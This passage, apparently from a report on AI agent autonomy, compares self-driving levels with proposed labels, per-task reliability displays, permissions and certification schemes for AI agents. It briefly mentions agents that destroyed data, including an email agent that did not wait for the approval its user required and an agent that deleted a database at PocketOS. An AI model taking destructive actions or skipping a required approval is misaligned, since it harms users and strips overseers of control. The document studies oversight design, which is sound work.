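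Scores were lowest for cars that do all the driving but only in certain conditions, such as on highways. The average was 1.62 when the system was named "Conditional Self-Driving". The definition implies that the person does none of the four tasks while the system is driving, so most of the mistakes were probably cautious ones. The survey therefore shows confusion more clearly than overtrust. Its respondents were about 62 years old on average. They had the definitions in front of them, and drivers relying on memory would probably do worse.

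Researchers can misuse the levels too. The Streetsblog opinion piece *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticizes a survey that graded drivers on whether their idea of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" matched SAE's definitions. It says the question was flawed and the problem lay with the survey's designers rather than the drivers. It adds that even a chart published by SAE oversimplifies level 3.

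A level also can't help someone who is wrong about what their own car can do. *Do I have it?*, by Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, says that many drivers misjudge this and that the confusion can be fatal. Several of the people whose agents destroyed data made a similar mistake in thinking a safeguard was still in place. Summer Yue might well have described her email agent as level 4, since she had told it to wait for her approval.

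Two simple labels for AI agents might be "proposes" and "acts". Like the "(Supervised)" that Tesla added to "Full Self-Driving", they would indicate something about the user's role. Pochampally and colleagues, who ran the student experiment with OpenClaw, similarly recommend that agents separate advice from action on screen. Nobody seems to have tested whether such labels change what people let an agent do.

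### Does knowing who is in control change trust?

The closest test is *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent represented each of 450 Americans in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants had given the researchers real personal information, including facts they didn't want the others in the chat to know. Some participants could approve or edit every message before the agent sent it, some approved only the messages that a second AI system flagged as sensitive, and the rest could only watch. Everyone learned beforehand how much control they would have.

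People who could only watch the agent didn't trust it significantly less than people who approved every message. This looks discouraging for labels, since plainly describing the missing checkpoint made no clear difference. But the agent wrote its messages the same way in both groups, so participants may have been rating the quality of its work, which approval doesn't change, rather than the whole arrangement. Each person also saw only one arrangement, whereas the OpenClaw students could compare five tasks and did trust the agent less when it sent an email.

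Trust was highest among people who approved only the flagged messages. They were also the most likely to recognise when the agent had revealed something sensitive, at 68%, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. These figures cover only people whose agent could use all their personal information, about 50 in each group, so the six-point gap between the two approval groups is about three people and could easily be chance.

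That extra trust wasn't entirely deserved, because the flagging system missed about 16% of the sensitive messages in the study, and in this arrangement a missed message went out without approval. Participants who experienced a missed warning generally trusted the agent less.

Participants' trust rose about twice as much when the agent had no personal information as when it asked for approval only on flagged messages. Both increases are relative to an agent that could use all of a participant's information and needed approval for every message. Zhang and colleagues described the arrangements in words and didn't test whether a level number would have any effect.

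### Showing reliability for each task

A company could show an agent's success rate for each kind of work instead of classifying the whole agent. The manager in the earlier example would then see 98% for code changes and 78% for database clean-ups, rather than 88% for "the agent".

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests testing whether estimates based on an agent's measured consistency and predictability calibrate users' trust better than the agent's stated confidence. It also proposes delegating tasks fully where agents are consistent and safe, and keeping human checkpoints where they are less predictable. Both ideas are still research questions for AI agents. In the older experiments with automated devices, separate feedback or voices for each component helped only partly.

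A display could also make the original mistake more convincing. If the 98% is measured only on finished changes after review, a manager could read it as the agent's success rate without review. The display would have to show the agent's results and the reviewers' results separately, for example that 10% of the agent's changes were faulty and reviewers caught 80% of those.

Narrow categories also contain less evidence. If 1,000 jobs without a failure are split equally among 50 categories, each category has only 20 successes. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 14% for each category, compared with 0.3% for all the jobs together. A screen showing 100% success in all 50 categories would look very precise, even though the agent might fail one time in seven in any one of them.

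### Permissions for each type of action

A label works only if it changes how people behave. Permissions limit what an agent can do, so they can prevent harm even when people trust the agent too much.

Pochampally and colleagues propose permissions like those on a mobile phone. A user might have the agent ask every time before it sends an email, ask once before it writes files, and search files without asking. When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews before actions. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

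The students' answers show demand for such controls, but the study didn't test whether the controls work. Pochampally and colleagues also worry that people given too many choices may settle for permissions that are much too loose or too strict. Someone setting permissions for 12 types of action in each of five apps would have 60 choices to make. A few sensible defaults, such as always asking before permanent deletion, would probably protect more people than a long menu of settings.

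The software has to enforce the permissions, and it didn't enforce Yue's instruction to wait for approval. An "ask before deleting" label on a settings page would have made no difference at PocketOS if the agent could still use the same access token.

### Approving one deployment at a time

The World Economic Forum's later playbook, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), proposes a written authorization for each workflow in which a company uses an agent. This Agent Capability and Authorization Profile lists which actions the agent may take freely, which it may take only under certain conditions, and which it may never take. It also names the people responsible and states what evidence they need before giving the agent more authority.

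Under this scheme, our coding agent would need one profile for proposing changes and another for altering the live database. Good results from the reviewed work would not be enough to authorize the unreviewed work. This scheme blocks the mistaken inference more directly than the other proposals do, because someone has to ask for evidence from the new setting.

Because a human checkpoint may be weak, the playbook also recommends rotating approvers, concentrating review on consequential actions and regularly testing reviewers on cases with known answers. The World Economic Forum developed the playbook through workshops and interviews with practitioners, which are a good way to find out what companies need but don't show that the profiles prevent accidents.

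Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue certificates for agents. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the agent gained a tool that could alter a database, its developer would have to renew the certificate.

To determine an agent's level, evaluators would let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then give it more and more help until it reached a required success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not how much damage it does when it fails. If the required rate were 95%, an agent could qualify for level 5 even if it deleted a database in each of the other 5% of its attempts. The evaluators would need a separate limit on serious failures.

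Separate approvals also take time. A company with agents in 40 workflows would need 40 profiles, and a busy manager might copy most of a new profile from the previous one. The new profile would then be complete, but much of its evidence would come from a different workflow.

### Can a label attract too much trust?

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people with varied experience of AI about labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The interviewees saw colour-coded labels rating two image-recognition models on properties such as accuracy, robustness and energy use. Many liked how quickly they could compare the models. One said that with such a label you don't have to read the sources any more, because "you just know how good" the models are.

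Several people had misunderstood the ratings. One took "robustness", which here meant resistance to deliberately altered images, to mean that the model rarely made things up. Another asked what a green rating meant for him. Others couldn't tell how the separate ratings combined into an overall grade. Buyers could misread a label for agents in the same way, for example by taking a green "autonomy" rating to mean that the agent was safe to leave unsupervised.

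Interviewees also distinguished between trusting an AI system and trusting its label. Nearly half worried about the certifying authority, for instance that someone might bribe or trick it into giving a better rating. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether trust labels for AI increase trust. Their own study was small, didn't cover agents and didn't measure whether anyone used a model differently after seeing its label.

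Sellers would have reasons to manipulate agent levels too. A company might advertise level 5 to customers who want to save on staff, then describe the same product to a regulator as level 4 because its approval step is on by default. Both descriptions could be accurate, since customers can turn that step off. Showing the current level on screen and updating it when the setting changes would help the person using the agent, but not a manager who saw only the brochure.

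Independent certification would make it harder for sellers to pick their own level, but the certifier's reputation can also mislead people. One interviewee said a label with a university's stamp seemed more trustworthy. If a respected institute certified an agent for editing documents, its stamp might also reassure a buyer who planned to connect the agent to a live database, a use the institute had never tested.
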